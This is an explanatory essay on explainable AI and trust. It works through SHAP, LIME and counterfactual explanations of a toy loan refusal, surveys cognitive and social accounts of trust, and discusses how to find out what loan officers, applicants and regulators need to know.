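# Cognitive and social accounts of trust in explainable AI, and how to explain an AI decision so that the explanation works

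## What it means to explain an AI system and to trust one

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods and practices people use to make an AI system's outputs understandable. The idea dates back at least to the 1970s, when MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections from hand-written rules, could list the rules behind each diagnosis. Systems that learn from data usually have no such list, so much of the field's research now aims to find a substitute.

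ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards organisations, defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for" a system's behaviour. The word "given" matters because a table of model weights may satisfy the engineer who built a system without helping its customers understand it. It therefore makes little sense to call a system explainable without saying to whom. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper on financial regulation from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), treats explainability as a matter of degree and counts consumer trust among the things that depend on it.

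*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of relevant philosophy and psychology, describes the working hypothesis behind much of explainable AI: people who can see into a system will understand it better and therefore trust it. Better understanding may not lead to trust, however. According to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, experiments on whether transparency raises trust have given mixed results. They suspect that this is partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

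### One refusal, explained two ways

Take a lender that scores loan applicants with a very small formula:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) + years in current job

The lender approves anyone who scores 10 or more. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and 3 years in the job scores 6 + 3 = 9, so the lender refuses. Real credit models use far more than two facts, but anyone can check this one by hand.

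A feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The simplest version lists the terms of the sum, here 6 points from income and 3 from time in the job. This is accurate but barely helps the applicant, because both numbers are positive and neither shows what went wrong. Most attribution methods therefore measure from a reference point. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, measures from the average output. *P$^2$CE* (2026), a paper on generating counterfactuals, lists SHAP among the most widely used methods for explaining single outputs and states its defining property, which is that the average output plus all the shares equals the output being explained.

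Suppose the lender's average applicant earns £40,000 and has 2 years in the job, which makes the average score 10. SHAP starts from this average and swaps in the refused applicant's facts one at a time. Changing the income to £30,000 lowers the score from 10 to 8, so income gets a share of −2. Changing the job tenure to 3 years raises it from 8 to 9, so tenure gets +1. Adding both shares to the average gives the applicant's score, 10 − 2 + 1 = 9. Swapping tenure first gives the same shares because the formula is a plain sum. In a model where the inputs interact, the order would matter, so SHAP averages the shares over every possible order.

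Suppose instead that the lender's average applicant earns £30,000 and has 5 years in the job. The average score is then 11, income's share is 0, and tenure's is −2. The applicant and the score haven't changed, but the shortfall is now attributed to tenure instead of income. Both attributions are correct, but each depends on its comparison group, so an explanation that doesn't specify the group is incomplete.

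LIME, the other common attribution method, fits a simpler model to the system's behaviour around a single case and reports that model's weights. Applied to this lender's score, it would only recover the weights 2 and 1. It is more useful on complex models, though *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) notes concerns about the stability of its results.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one with every automated decision, favourable or not. They define it as a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other specified values and everything else had stayed the same. The refused applicant is one point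 short. The lender would have approved the application with an income of £35,000 and the same 3 years in the job, with 4 years and the same £30,000, or with £32,500 and three and a half years.

Someone has to decide how large a change in income equals a year of work before we can say which of these changes is smallest. Wachter and colleagues define the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters values as little as possible, but concede that it will often be more helpful to give several different counterfactuals, chosen based on what the person can actually change.

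An attribution explains why the lender refused, while a counterfactual gives the applicant a target. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) draws this contrast using its own example of a refused borrower. A counterfactual also tells the applicant that another £5,000 of income would have been enough without revealing the formula. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage because companies have an interest in keeping their algorithms secret. An applicant who receives both counterfactuals can still work out that the lender treats a year in the job as worth £5,000 of income. The target holds only as long as the lender keeps the same rule, which is one of several limits that matter when people act on such advice.

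*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also includes rules, examples and concepts among the families of explanation, so a lender might instead show the applicant a similar past case. The applicant may also never see a number. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* reports that financial institutions are experimenting with language models that turn attributions and policy rules into ordinary prose for staff. The risk is that the prose sounds right but does not match what the scoring model did.

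### The officer, the applicant and the regulator

Three people with different relations to the system may want an explanation of this refusal. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) sorts the literature partly by whether the person doing the trusting is a user, a subject or a controller.

The loan officer is a user, someone who knowingly works with the system to get a task done. A score of 9 is just below the threshold of 10, so the officer wants to know whether to follow the score in this case or send the file to a colleague. The applicant is a subject, someone affected by the system's decisions. Subjects did not choose the system and cannot decline to use it, and many learn about it only when a decision goes against them. The applicant wants a reason, and perhaps a way to get a different decision.

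The regulator is a controller. Knowles and colleagues use this term for anyone who builds, buys, monitors or regulates a system, because all of these people help determine what it is like by applying formal criteria. A regulator may care little about one refusal but a lot about whether the weight on job tenure disadvantages, for example, parents returning to work. The term could be confused with "data controller" in European data protection law, which means the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data. In the example, only the lender is a data controller.

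Controllers differ a good deal from one another, and ISO/IEC has separate entries for developers, auditors, regulators and policy makers. Grouping them together is still useful for explaining, because the gap that causes most trouble is between controllers and the system's users and subjects. Knowles and colleagues point out that controllers may apply different criteria from the other two groups. For example, a formula can pass a statistical fairness test and still seem unfair to the people it scores.

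### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In everyday speech, an officer who follows the score "trusts" it, and the research literature often uses the word just as loosely. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust more strictly, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions in the expectation that they will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose, as an applicant does when handing over bank statements and letting the lender decide.

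Trust also differs from predictability because it involves a willingness to be vulnerable. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, and for that reason they will not risk bringing bad news. Likewise, a lender that reliably exploited its customers would be predictable but not trusted.

Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between two parties in an organisation, each able to act of its own will, which a scoring formula cannot do. Some philosophers conclude that people can only rely on machines, not trust them, because an object cannot betray anyone. This objection is much stronger against talk of trusting the formula than against talk of trusting the lender. Knowles and colleagues separate three things that people may trust when they "trust AI", and an applicant can trust one while distrusting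 another. The three are the technology, the organisation that develops or deploys it, and the structures around both, such as laws and sanctions.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. A loan officer whose employer requires the score relies on it with or without trusting it. Another officer may trust the score and still recheck large loans by hand. Scharowski and colleagues show how easily trust and reliance are confused. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and defined trust as how often participants followed the machine's output. Cheng and colleagues tested ways of explaining a university admissions algorithm and measured trust with a questionnaire. Explanations raised "trust" in the hotel study and left it unchanged in the admissions study, but the hotel study measured reliance, and only the questionnaire asked about an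 attitude. One failure of reliance is overreliance, which means following the output when it is wrong.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a system or organisation deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of how researchers evaluate user trust, warns that trustworthiness influences trust but does not fully determine it, since trust also depends on the person's expertise and personality. People can therefore trust a bad lender or distrust a good one. The goal is warranted trust, a term from Jacovi and colleagues that *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) glosses as trust "caused" by the AI's trustworthiness. An officer who trusts a sound formula because the screen looks professional would have trusted a poor formula on the same screen, so the trust is unwarranted even though the formula is sound.

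Mayer and colleagues reduce a long list of proposals about what makes someone deserve trust to three grounds: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a particular domain. A lender, for example, may be good at predicting who repays a mortgage and bad at judging the self-employed. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable, so most applicants would not see much integrity in a lender that consistently pursued profit at all costs. Mayer and colleagues define all three as the trusting party perceives them, though, and perceptions can be wrong.

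The grounds can vary independently, and too little of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, before people have had time to observe benevolence. If they are right, integrity should matter a lot to loan applicants, many of whom deal with a given lender only once.

The two explanations of the refusal seem to give the applicant little reason for trust on any of these grounds. The shares of −2 and +1 show how the score came about, but they don't establish even ability, because the applicant still doesn't know whether people who score 9 repay less often than people who score 10. They also give no information about the lender's motives or principles. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues argue more generally in *Social Explainability of AI* that technical explanations typically address whether a system can do its job,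 while judging benevolence and integrity requires information about its purpose and the values behind it.

### Two meanings of "social"

Kroeger and colleagues call this further information a social explanation. It covers who made, governs and certifies a system, and for what purpose, whereas a technical explanation covers how the system computes. They compare this with air travel, where most passengers know little about how the plane works and have never met the pilot, but trust the arrangements that govern both.

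Miller also calls explanations social, but in a different sense. For Miller, an explanation is a transfer of knowledge within a conversation or other interaction, in which the explainer adapts what they say to what they think the listener already believes. "Social" here describes how people explain things and doesn't limit what an explanation can contain.

An explanation can easily be social in one of these senses and not the other. If the officer telephones the applicant, asks what is puzzling and talks through the weight given to income, the explanation is social in Miller's sense and technical in content. A printed line on the refusal letter saying that an outside body has certified the scoring system is social in Kroeger's sense, although no exchange has taken place. People confuse the two partly because an exchange can supply evidence about an institution. An officer who answers questions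 frankly shows the applicant something about the lender. But a charming officer can also win trust for a bad formula, and Kroeger and colleagues caution that the ability to win trust need not reflect trustworthiness.

Researchers disagree about where trust in AI comes from. On the cognitive account, people come to trust a system mainly by understanding it, while on the social account their trust depends mainly on their relations with, and judgements about, the people and institutions responsible for it. Knowles and colleagues find that researchers studying trust in AI largely favour the cognitive view, and that those working on fairness and accountability give more attention to the social one.

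Anyone who has to explain the refusal, or judge someone else's explanation of it, should therefore begin by deciding which of these the recipient's trust ought to rest on. That choice shapes what the recipient needs to know, which the explainer has to find out rather than guess. The explainer then has to make the explanation intuitive without making it misleading, and leave the recipient free to judge the decision, contest it or act on it. All of this should be done before the explainer holds the exchange itself and accounts for who is responsible for the system. The last step is to test whether the recipient understood, and whether trust went up for a sound system and down for a poor one.

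## Deciding whether trust should rest on understanding or on social grounds

A lender that wants applicants to trust its scoring formula because they understand it will write to them about income and job tenure. If it wants their trust to rest on the competence and decency of the people who run the formula, it will write about who built and checks the formula and what happens when it goes wrong. A refusal letter rarely has room to do both well, so the lender usually has to choose.

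### Two routes to trust

On the cognitive account, an explanation leads to trust by giving the recipient a mental model, which is a working picture of how the system gets from inputs to outputs. With that picture, the recipient can predict where the system is likely to fail and then trust it as far as it deserves. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) presents a recent version of this account. Its last step, from prediction to trust, comes from research on automation, where the aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what a system can do.

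*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how understanding a model can help people decide when to trust it. A credit-scoring model is right only half the time, but its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose it is right about 80% of employees and 20% of self-employed people, and the lender sees equal numbers of each. A loan officer who doesn't know this should ignore the model. An officer who learns the pattern can follow the model for employees, do the opposite for the self-employed, and be right 80% of the time, even though the model hasn't improved.

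In the social account, the recipient's trust in a system depends on how competent they think the people responsible for it are and what they think those people want. The recipient judges this from their own dealings with those people or from what others report. They do not need to know how the system computes.

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a case that fits the social account well. In Aspern Seestadt, a district of Vienna, the researchers Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a digital platform that showed people their carbon footprints. The platform included detailed information about its data sources, calculations and limitations. Residents appreciated this information, but it made little difference to their experience of the tool or to whether they meant to use it. They trusted the platform largely because they believed that researchers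 had made it, rather than a for-profit company. However, this is a single project, and the residents had helped to create the platform, which made the setting very favourable to social trust.

Either basis for trust can fail. Knowles and colleagues note that explanations take time and effort to absorb, that some recipients can't use them however hard they try, and that nobody can watch a system at every moment. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, came to trust models without good reason.

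Trust based on social grounds can fail when people misjudge those they deal with. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) recall the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients dealt with her often and very likely trusted her, but they didn't know she was unqualified and could hardly have learned it by talking to her.

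### What researchers have assumed

Knowles and colleagues drew the contrast between cognitive and social trust from a literature survey. They started with texts collected by a working group at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and academics. The group's 30 members proposed texts and removed any that at least two of them objected to, which left 78. They then noticed that the collection leaned towards explainability and added more texts to fill the gaps, including social science on trust in general. Knowles and colleagues looked in these texts for answers to five questions and found three broad answers to each.

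| Question | Answers in the literature |
|---|---|
| Who is trusting? | A user, a subject or a controller |
| In what? | The technology, the organisation, or structures such as laws |
| On what basis? | Cognitive, social or affective |
| With what goal? | To gain, maintain or restore trust |
| Why does it matter? | For better decisions, for wider uptake, or as something valuable in itself |

Five questions with three possible answers each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so two papers on "trust in AI" may have almost nothing in common. In practice, much of the literature falls into just a few of these combinations. Work on explanation typically concerns a user who trusts a technology because they understand it and makes better decisions as a result.

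The second collection consisted of 57 papers from the 2018 to 2021 meetings of a leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, about a quarter of everything the conference had published. Here too, the papers on transparency and explanation mostly assumed the cognitive view, though some of the explanation papers had begun to question it. One found that contrastive explanations, which show why a model gave one output and not another, helped users understand the model's errors but did not make them trust it more.

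Few of these papers define trust, so Knowles and colleagues often had to infer what the writers meant by it. Their survey is good evidence that explainability researchers took the cognitive account for granted up to 2021, but it can't show whether they were right to do so.

### Where feelings fit, and why the two accounts overlap

The table lists a third kind of trust, affective trust, which rests on an emotional bond and produces a sense of betrayal when broken. Knowles and colleagues count both cognitive and social trust as rational, because in each the recipient has reasons to believe that something deserves trust. They suggest that feelings play a larger part when such reasons are scarce, as they are for people who know AI mainly through stories about frightening robots.

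Psychologists often use the word "cognitive" more broadly than Knowles and colleagues do. In a 1995 study of trust between colleagues at work, McAllister contrasted trust based on affect with trust based on cognition, by which he meant evidence that a colleague is competent and reliable. Much of that evidence would count as social in Knowles and colleagues' scheme. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), defines cognitive trust in McAllister's broad way, and so does Rehman. A study that reports high "cognitive trust" may therefore show only that people think a system works, not that they understand how it works.

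Castelfranchi and Falcone call their theory of trust "socio-cognitive". They treat trust as someone's beliefs about what a party they depend on can and will do. If they are right, judging a lender's motives takes as much thought as judging its formula. The cognitive and social accounts then differ over whether the recipient needs beliefs about how the system works or about the people responsible for it. Most people have some of each, and the practical question is which beliefs their trust should mainly rest on.

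### How closely explanation and trust go together

If the cognitive account is right, people should trust explainable systems more, at least when the systems are good. Atf and Lewis looked for this pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 on explainability and trust, found 1,305, and kept 90. The pooled correlation was 0.196, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability statistically account for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

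Atf and Lewis also give the figure as 0.194 in places, but the difference hardly matters. More importantly, their abstract calls the correlation moderate, but it is better described as weak, since they later define correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak.

The correlation also varies a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to nearly 0.4, depending on the system and the people, so the average correlation is of little use to someone who has to explain a particular system.

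Atf and Lewis's definition of trust is a more serious limitation. They set out to study trust as confidence and predictability, leaving out its emotional side. Predictability is a poor proxy for trust. If trust partly means being able to predict a system, then an explanation that helps people predict it raises trust almost by definition. This should have favoured the cognitive account, so the correlation of 0.2 is even weaker support for that account than it appears.

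That argument is limited, because the pooled studies measured trust in their own ways and may not have shared this definition. Atf and Lewis don't use it consistently either. Later in the paper, they describe trust as a decision to rely on something nobody can fully understand, predict or control, which is close to the opposite.

Atf and Lewis also don't make clear what kind of studies they pooled. They excluded qualitative and mixed studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 of their 90 studies as having used qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation, to measure trust. Both statements can be true if those 30 studies also reported statistics. But interviews don't produce a correlation by themselves, and Atf and Lewis don't explain where the correlations came from, which leaves a third of their sample in doubt.

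Even without these problems, a correlation wouldn't show that explanations cause trust, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. And if explanations do raise trust, they might raise it in bad systems as much as in good ones. A weak result for explanation also isn't strong evidence for the social account, because Atf and Lewis didn't compare explainability with what people thought of the developers. Testing one account against the other takes an experiment in which some people receive technical explanations and others receive social ones.

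Rehman's survey covers more of the cognitive chain. In May and June 2026, 342 AI users in South Korea each rated an AI system they had chosen and used. People who found their system more explainable tended to say they understood it better (a standardised coefficient of 0.349), and people who said they understood it better tended to trust it more (0.388). The whole route from explanation through understanding to trust has a strength of about 0.14, the product of the two coefficients. Trust was more strongly associated with believing that the system was usually right (0.492) than with feeling that one understood it.

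All of these are people's own ratings, collected at one point in time. Rehman even measured calibration by asking people whether their trust matched the system's performance, and someone who trusts a bad system would probably say yes too. The survey therefore does not test the most important link, whether understanding a system helps people predict its failures.

### Trusting the reasoning or trusting the record

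The result for accuracy suggests that trust can also rest on the system's record, which neither chain emphasizes. Jacovi and colleagues include this ground in their theory, which starts from the idea that people trust a system to do something in particular, called a contract. An applicant might trust a formula not to discriminate by race without trusting it to predict repayment. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Warranted trust depends on this ability, so it would fall if the system were made worse at keeping the contract. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust of a poor system one of the proper aims of explanation.

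They then distinguish two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The recipient must understand how the system actually reaches its outputs and find that this matches their own idea of good reasoning. The refused applicant can check that 2 × 3 + 3 = 9, but probably has no view on whether a year in a job should count for as much as £5,000 of income. Without such a view, the applicant has no grounds for intrinsic trust in the formula, even if they understand it perfectly. Someone who believes that postcodes should play no part in lending can gain some intrinsic trust just from learning that the formula ignores them, even if they know little else about it.

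Extrinsic trust rests on evidence of how the system behaves, such as its results on test cases, its performance in real use, or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. People trust doctors in much the same way, because of a long history of correct diagnoses or a degree from a demanding medical school. Jacovi and colleagues stress that this is trust in the evaluation, which is less reliable the more future cases differ from the tested ones. For example, a formula that predicted repayment well during a boom may do badly in a recession.

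Few loan applicants will see a system's test results, and fewer could judge them, so they have to take someone's word for the system's record. Jacovi and colleagues note that deciding which expert to believe is a matter of trust between people. Quoting an accuracy figure doesn't remove the need for that trust. Knowles and colleagues cite experimental evidence that people give more weight to a model's predictions after seeing that it is accurate, but generally not after merely being told so. The record can be first-hand evidence about the system for a loan officer who sees which borrowers repay, but for an applicant it is mostly evidence about whoever vouches for it, so the applicant's trust still rests mostly on social grounds.

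Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what justifies relying on an AI system. Advocates of transparency want to see inside it. Durán and Pozzi object that the tools for looking inside complex models are also models, which may be biased or mistaken. Each tool has to be checked with another, until someone reaches one that people can examine directly or accepts one on faith. They also argue that seeing how a system reaches an output doesn't show that the output is right. In their example, a model labels faces as criminal or not, and we would learn nothing about the causes of crime from knowing which facial features it used.

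The alternative Durán and Pozzi discuss is computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's outputs if the process that produced them is right more often than not. Evidence of reliability comes from technical testing, the science built into the system, and scrutiny by other experts. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge that a generally reliable system may still tell a patient with cancer that they are healthy, and that users may have only a few indicators of reliability and so give them too much weight.

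### If you can check it, do you need to trust it?

The cognitive account is awkward because a full enough explanation seems to remove the need for trust. People need trust when they depend on something they can't fully check. An officer who can use an explanation to check every score is in the same position as a customer who counts their change and so doesn't need to trust the cashier.

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) defines trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. In its fullest form, trust comes with a belief that the thing deserves it. Explainability therefore fosters trust only if it gives people good reason to believe that a system is trustworthy, and if they monitor it less because of that belief.

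They illustrate the possibilities with physicians who use a diagnostic AI. One has good reason to trust it and rarely checks it, having used it many times and learned its typical errors. A more cautious colleague also finds it useful but keeps checking. An enthusiast trusts it without checking because other doctors praised it or because its interface is pleasant. A newcomer has no opinion yet and checks a lot.

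Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations don't give a user like the physician good reason to monitor the AI less. Testing establishes how reliable the system is, and users can learn the results without any explanation of how it works. Checking whether an explanation of an output makes sense is itself a form of monitoring. So an explanation may help the physician use the AI well, but it doesn't justify trusting the AI more.

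An explanation can, however, justify more trust in the physician and the AI as a pair. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the AI because it is more accurate on average than doctors of similar experience. An explanation then shows that the parts of the image that mattered most to the AI's prediction are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist overrules it with good reason. A patient can trust this pair more than the AI alone because the dermatologist doesn't trust the AI completely.

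This answer depends on how Ferrario and Loi define trust. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, an officer can trust a score fully and still recheck the largest loans, whereas Ferrario and Loi would say that this officer trusts the score a little less. They also seem too quick to dismiss the idea that explanations can be evidence of reliability. Past tests are weaker evidence when circumstances change, and an officer who knows that the formula relies heavily on job tenure might foresee trouble in a recession before any defaults appear.

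Ferrario and Loi acknowledge that they argue from first principles and that researchers still need to measure how reliable such pairs are. The patient loses the benefit if explanations mostly persuade physicians to accept the AI's mistakes, and experiments on reliance are needed to find out whether they do.

### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Many philosophers would object that this discussion misuses the word "trust". As Durán and Pozzi describe the standard view, trust is reliance plus something extra, such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment. It makes sense to feel betrayed by a friend who reveals your secret, but not by a light bulb that fails. For critics such as Ryan and Hatherley, AI is like the light bulb. It has no goodwill and can't take on commitments, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Ryan argues that if we stop requiring goodwill and commitment, and count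 a good prediction of AI's behaviour as enough, only reliance is left.

Bryson adds the practical worry that if people come to see the system as what earns or breaks trust, the companies behind it can blame it for harm they are responsible for. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that "the algorithm" made the decision.

Defenders of trust in AI have several replies, and Durán and Pozzi find a weakness in each. Starke and colleagues credit AI systems with a minimal kind of agency, based on their role in human arrangements, but such limited agents can hardly bear responsibility for their failures. Ferrario and colleagues avoid the question of agency by defining trust as reliance without monitoring. But people rely on many things without monitoring them, so it isn't clear what the concept of trust adds. Nickel suggests that physicians trust developers through the AI when they give it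 some discretion over medical decisions, while Sutrop holds that talk of trusting AI is really about trusting the people and institutions behind it. Both accounts place responsibility with people, but systems that learn may behave in ways their developers could not have foreseen.

*Keep Trusting*, another reply to the objection, offers a compromise in which trust in AI and trust between people share a core but are distinct notions. Everett and colleagues add that people treat AI as something they can trust, whatever philosophers conclude. In one study they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

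An explainer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but does have to consider what each side would accept as evidence. If the critics are right, technical explanations and test results can show at most that a system is fit to rely on, and only people and organisations can earn trust in the full sense. Nickel and Sutrop, who defend talk of trusting AI, reach much the same conclusion about who is responsible. It is therefore safest to give evidence that the score is accurate enough to act on, and separate evidence that the lender will treat people properly.

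### Choosing the ground for a particular recipient

Explainers can make the choice in four steps.

1. Identify the person and what they stand to lose. The officer risks approving a bad loan, and the applicant risks losing a loan they could have repaid. Without some risk of this kind, the question of trust doesn't arise.
2. Decide what they would be trusting, and to do what. "Trust our AI" is too vague. "Trust this score to predict repayment" and "trust this lender to correct its mistakes" are claims that someone could support or refute.
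3. List the evidence that this person could judge for themselves. It may concern the system's reasoning, its record, or the people responsible for it.
4. Choose the ground on which their evidence is best, and ask whether their trust would fall if the system or the organisation got worse. If it wouldn't, it isn't warranted.

For the loan officer, the steps lead to the cognitive account, supplemented by the system's track record. The officer is deciding whether to rely on a score, knows something about lending, and may see over time which borrowers repay. An explanation is useful if it helps the officer tell a sound score from a doubtful one, even if the officer's overall trust doesn't change.

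For the applicant's trust, however, the social account is the better guide. Knowles and colleagues question whether it makes sense to talk about subjects trusting the technology at all, since most subjects can't assess it. An applicant can more sensibly trust or distrust the lender. The applicant still needs to know why the lender refused the loan, to challenge the decision or apply again with a better chance, and the lender owes them that reason whether or not it increases trust.

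A regulator's job is to monitor the lender, so it should rely as little as possible on trust, whether based on understanding or on social grounds. It needs technical detail, test results and access to the lender's staff so that it can check the lender's claims itself. If it does this well and publishes its findings, applicants gain some independent evidence about the lender.

The basis for trust depends on the kind of system as well as the person. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which trust in Google Maps depended more on how well people thought it performed, while trust in autonomous killer drones depended more on whether people thought they were moral. A record of accurate results may be enough for route-finding, but it will not be enough where people mainly worry about what the system is for.

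Sometimes the third step turns up nothing. A lender may have a formula that no outsider has tested, keep its repayment data to itself, and give applicants nobody to contact. Applicants would be right to distrust it, and a more persuasive explanation would make them worse at judging it. The lender can still tell them why it refused a loan, but it should have the formula tested and give them someone to complain to before it asks for their trust.

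## Finding out what the recipient needs to know

A lender that wants to be trusted for its conduct still owes a refused applicant a reason, and it could truthfully give many. It could describe the formula, the applicant's score, the data behind the formula, or the changes that would lead to approval. Only some of these will help the applicant, while others may be more useful to the loan officer or the regulator. The lender should therefore find out what each person wants to know before choosing how to explain the decision.

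### Matching questions to explanations

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) compiled the XAI question bank, a list of questions that people ask about AI systems. They first worked out which questions each existing explanation technique could answer. They then interviewed 20 designers and other user-experience staff at IBM about what the users of their products wanted to know.

Six of the question bank's nine categories concern how a system gets from inputs to outputs. The table below applies them to the refused applicant, who earns £30,000, has been in the job for 3 years, and scored 9 when 10 was needed.

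| Question | Type of explanation | What the lender could tell the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system work? | The main inputs or rules of the whole system | "We add 2 points per £10,000 of income to 1 point per year in your job, and approve scores of 10 or more." |
| Why this result? | A feature attribution, a rule that covers the case, or similar cases with the same result | "Compared with our average applicant, you lost 2 points on income and gained 1 on time in the job." |
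| Why not the other result? | What separates this case from cases with the other result | "You were one point short. We approved someone with a year less in the job who earned £10,000 more." |
| What if something changed? | The output after a change that the person proposes | "With an income of £32,000 you would score 9.4, so we would still refuse." |
| How could I get another result? | A counterfactual explanation | "We would approve you with an income of £35,000, or with one more year in your job." |
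| What would keep this result the same? | The range within which the result holds | To an approved applicant with £40,000 and 4 years: "You would still qualify if your income fell to £30,000." |

The other three categories are the system's training data, its performance, and its output, including what people should use the output for. Attributions and counterfactuals don't answer these questions. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) instead recommend written documentation that covers, for example, where the data came from, how accurate the system is and where it tends to fail.

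"Why" and "why not" questions can need different answers. One of the IBM interviewees worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME, an attribution method, might show that the tool predicted poor sales for a pair of trousers because they were boot cut. That answer was relevant to the prediction but didn't help with choosing stock. The interviewee wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold any better.

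The same person may also ask different questions at different times. The interviewees said that people tend to ask about data and output when they start using a system, and "why" when it surprises them. In the first week, a loan officer may want to know which applicants' data the lender used to build the formula. A year later, the officer may only want to know why it refused someone who looked safe.

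### Getting people to state their questions

Liao, Pribić and colleagues tested a way of collecting such questions with a team building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admission. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses. They first asked how staff judged a patient's risk and what they did to prevent admissions, and then asked what people would want to know about the AI's predictions. When the purpose of a question wasn't obvious, they asked why the person would ask it and what a good answer would look like. The participants produced 54 questions, 3 to 12 each.

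The follow-up questions helped reveal what participants needed to know. One participant asked which algorithm made the predictions and why the team had chosen it. The literal answer, a recurrent neural network (a type of model suited to sequences such as a medical history), would not have helped her. When asked to say more, she explained that she wanted to know what the model might miss, so that she could tell when to rely on her own clinical experience instead.

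One participant, who had worked with AI a lot, asked 12 questions, the most of anyone. Liao and colleagues observed that experience with AI affected the number and variety of questions people asked. Someone who asks very little may therefore not know what they could ask. It can help to show such people the question bank and have them sort the questions by importance, an exercise Liao, Gruen and Miller suggest.

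A lender can't interview every applicant before writing to them, but it can interview a few dozen and review the complaints and phone enquiries that its current letters prompt.

### One refusal, three questions

The officer, the applicant and the regulator all want an explanation of the same score of 9, but an accurate explanation that suits one of them can be useless to another.

| Recipient | Question | Useful answer | Accurate but useless answer |
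|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | "Should I follow this score or send the file to a colleague?" | How often people who score 9 repay, and which kinds of applicant the formula misjudges | "The score is 9 because 2 × 3 + 3 = 9." |
| Applicant | "What would get me a loan?" | "An income of £35,000, or one more year in your job." | "Income contributed −2 and time in the job +1, compared with our average applicant." |
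| Regulator | "Does the weight on job tenure disadvantage parents returning to work?" | Refusal and repayment rates for returning parents and for other applicants | "This applicant needed another £5,000 of income." |

The officer can't tell from the arithmetic whether someone who scores 9 is a bad risk, and the lender may not know either. Because the lender refuses everyone who scores below 10, it has repayment records for people who score 9 only if officers sometimes overrule the formula or if it lent to such people before adopting the formula. Without those records, nobody knows how risky these applicants are, so the officer has good reason to ask a colleague.

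The attribution is no use to the applicant because it leaves out the threshold. An applicant who learns only that their income lowered their score by 2 points can't tell whether they narrowly missed approval or had no chance.

An explanation for the regulator might compare two people who each earn £35,000. One has been in the same job for 4 years, scores 11 and gets the loan. The other started a new job a year ago after a long parental leave, scores 8 and is refused. This pair shows how the formula could put returning parents at a disadvantage, but not how often it does, or whether short tenure makes them less likely to repay. For that, the regulator needs figures for many applicants, which no explanation of a single refusal can supply.

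### Checking whether a method suits the recipient

Once the lender knows the question, it has to check that its chosen method can answer it. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose a standard description for explanation methods, somewhat like the nutrition label on food. It has 36 items in five groups:

- Functional items cover what the method works on. Can it handle this kind of model and data? Does it explain one output, a group of outputs or the whole model? How much computing does it need?
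- Operational items cover how people use it. What do they need to know already? Can they ask for something different, or is the explanation fixed? Does it describe causes in the world or only the behaviour of the model?
- Usability items cover the explanation from the recipient's side. Does it match what the model does, and does it hold for similar cases? Can the recipient act on it? Is it short enough, and does it take account of what they already believe?
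- Safety items cover side effects and stability. Does the explanation reveal private data or trade secrets, or help people to game the system? Does the method give the same explanation twice for the same case?
- Validation items cover evidence. Has anyone tested the method with people, or in simulations?

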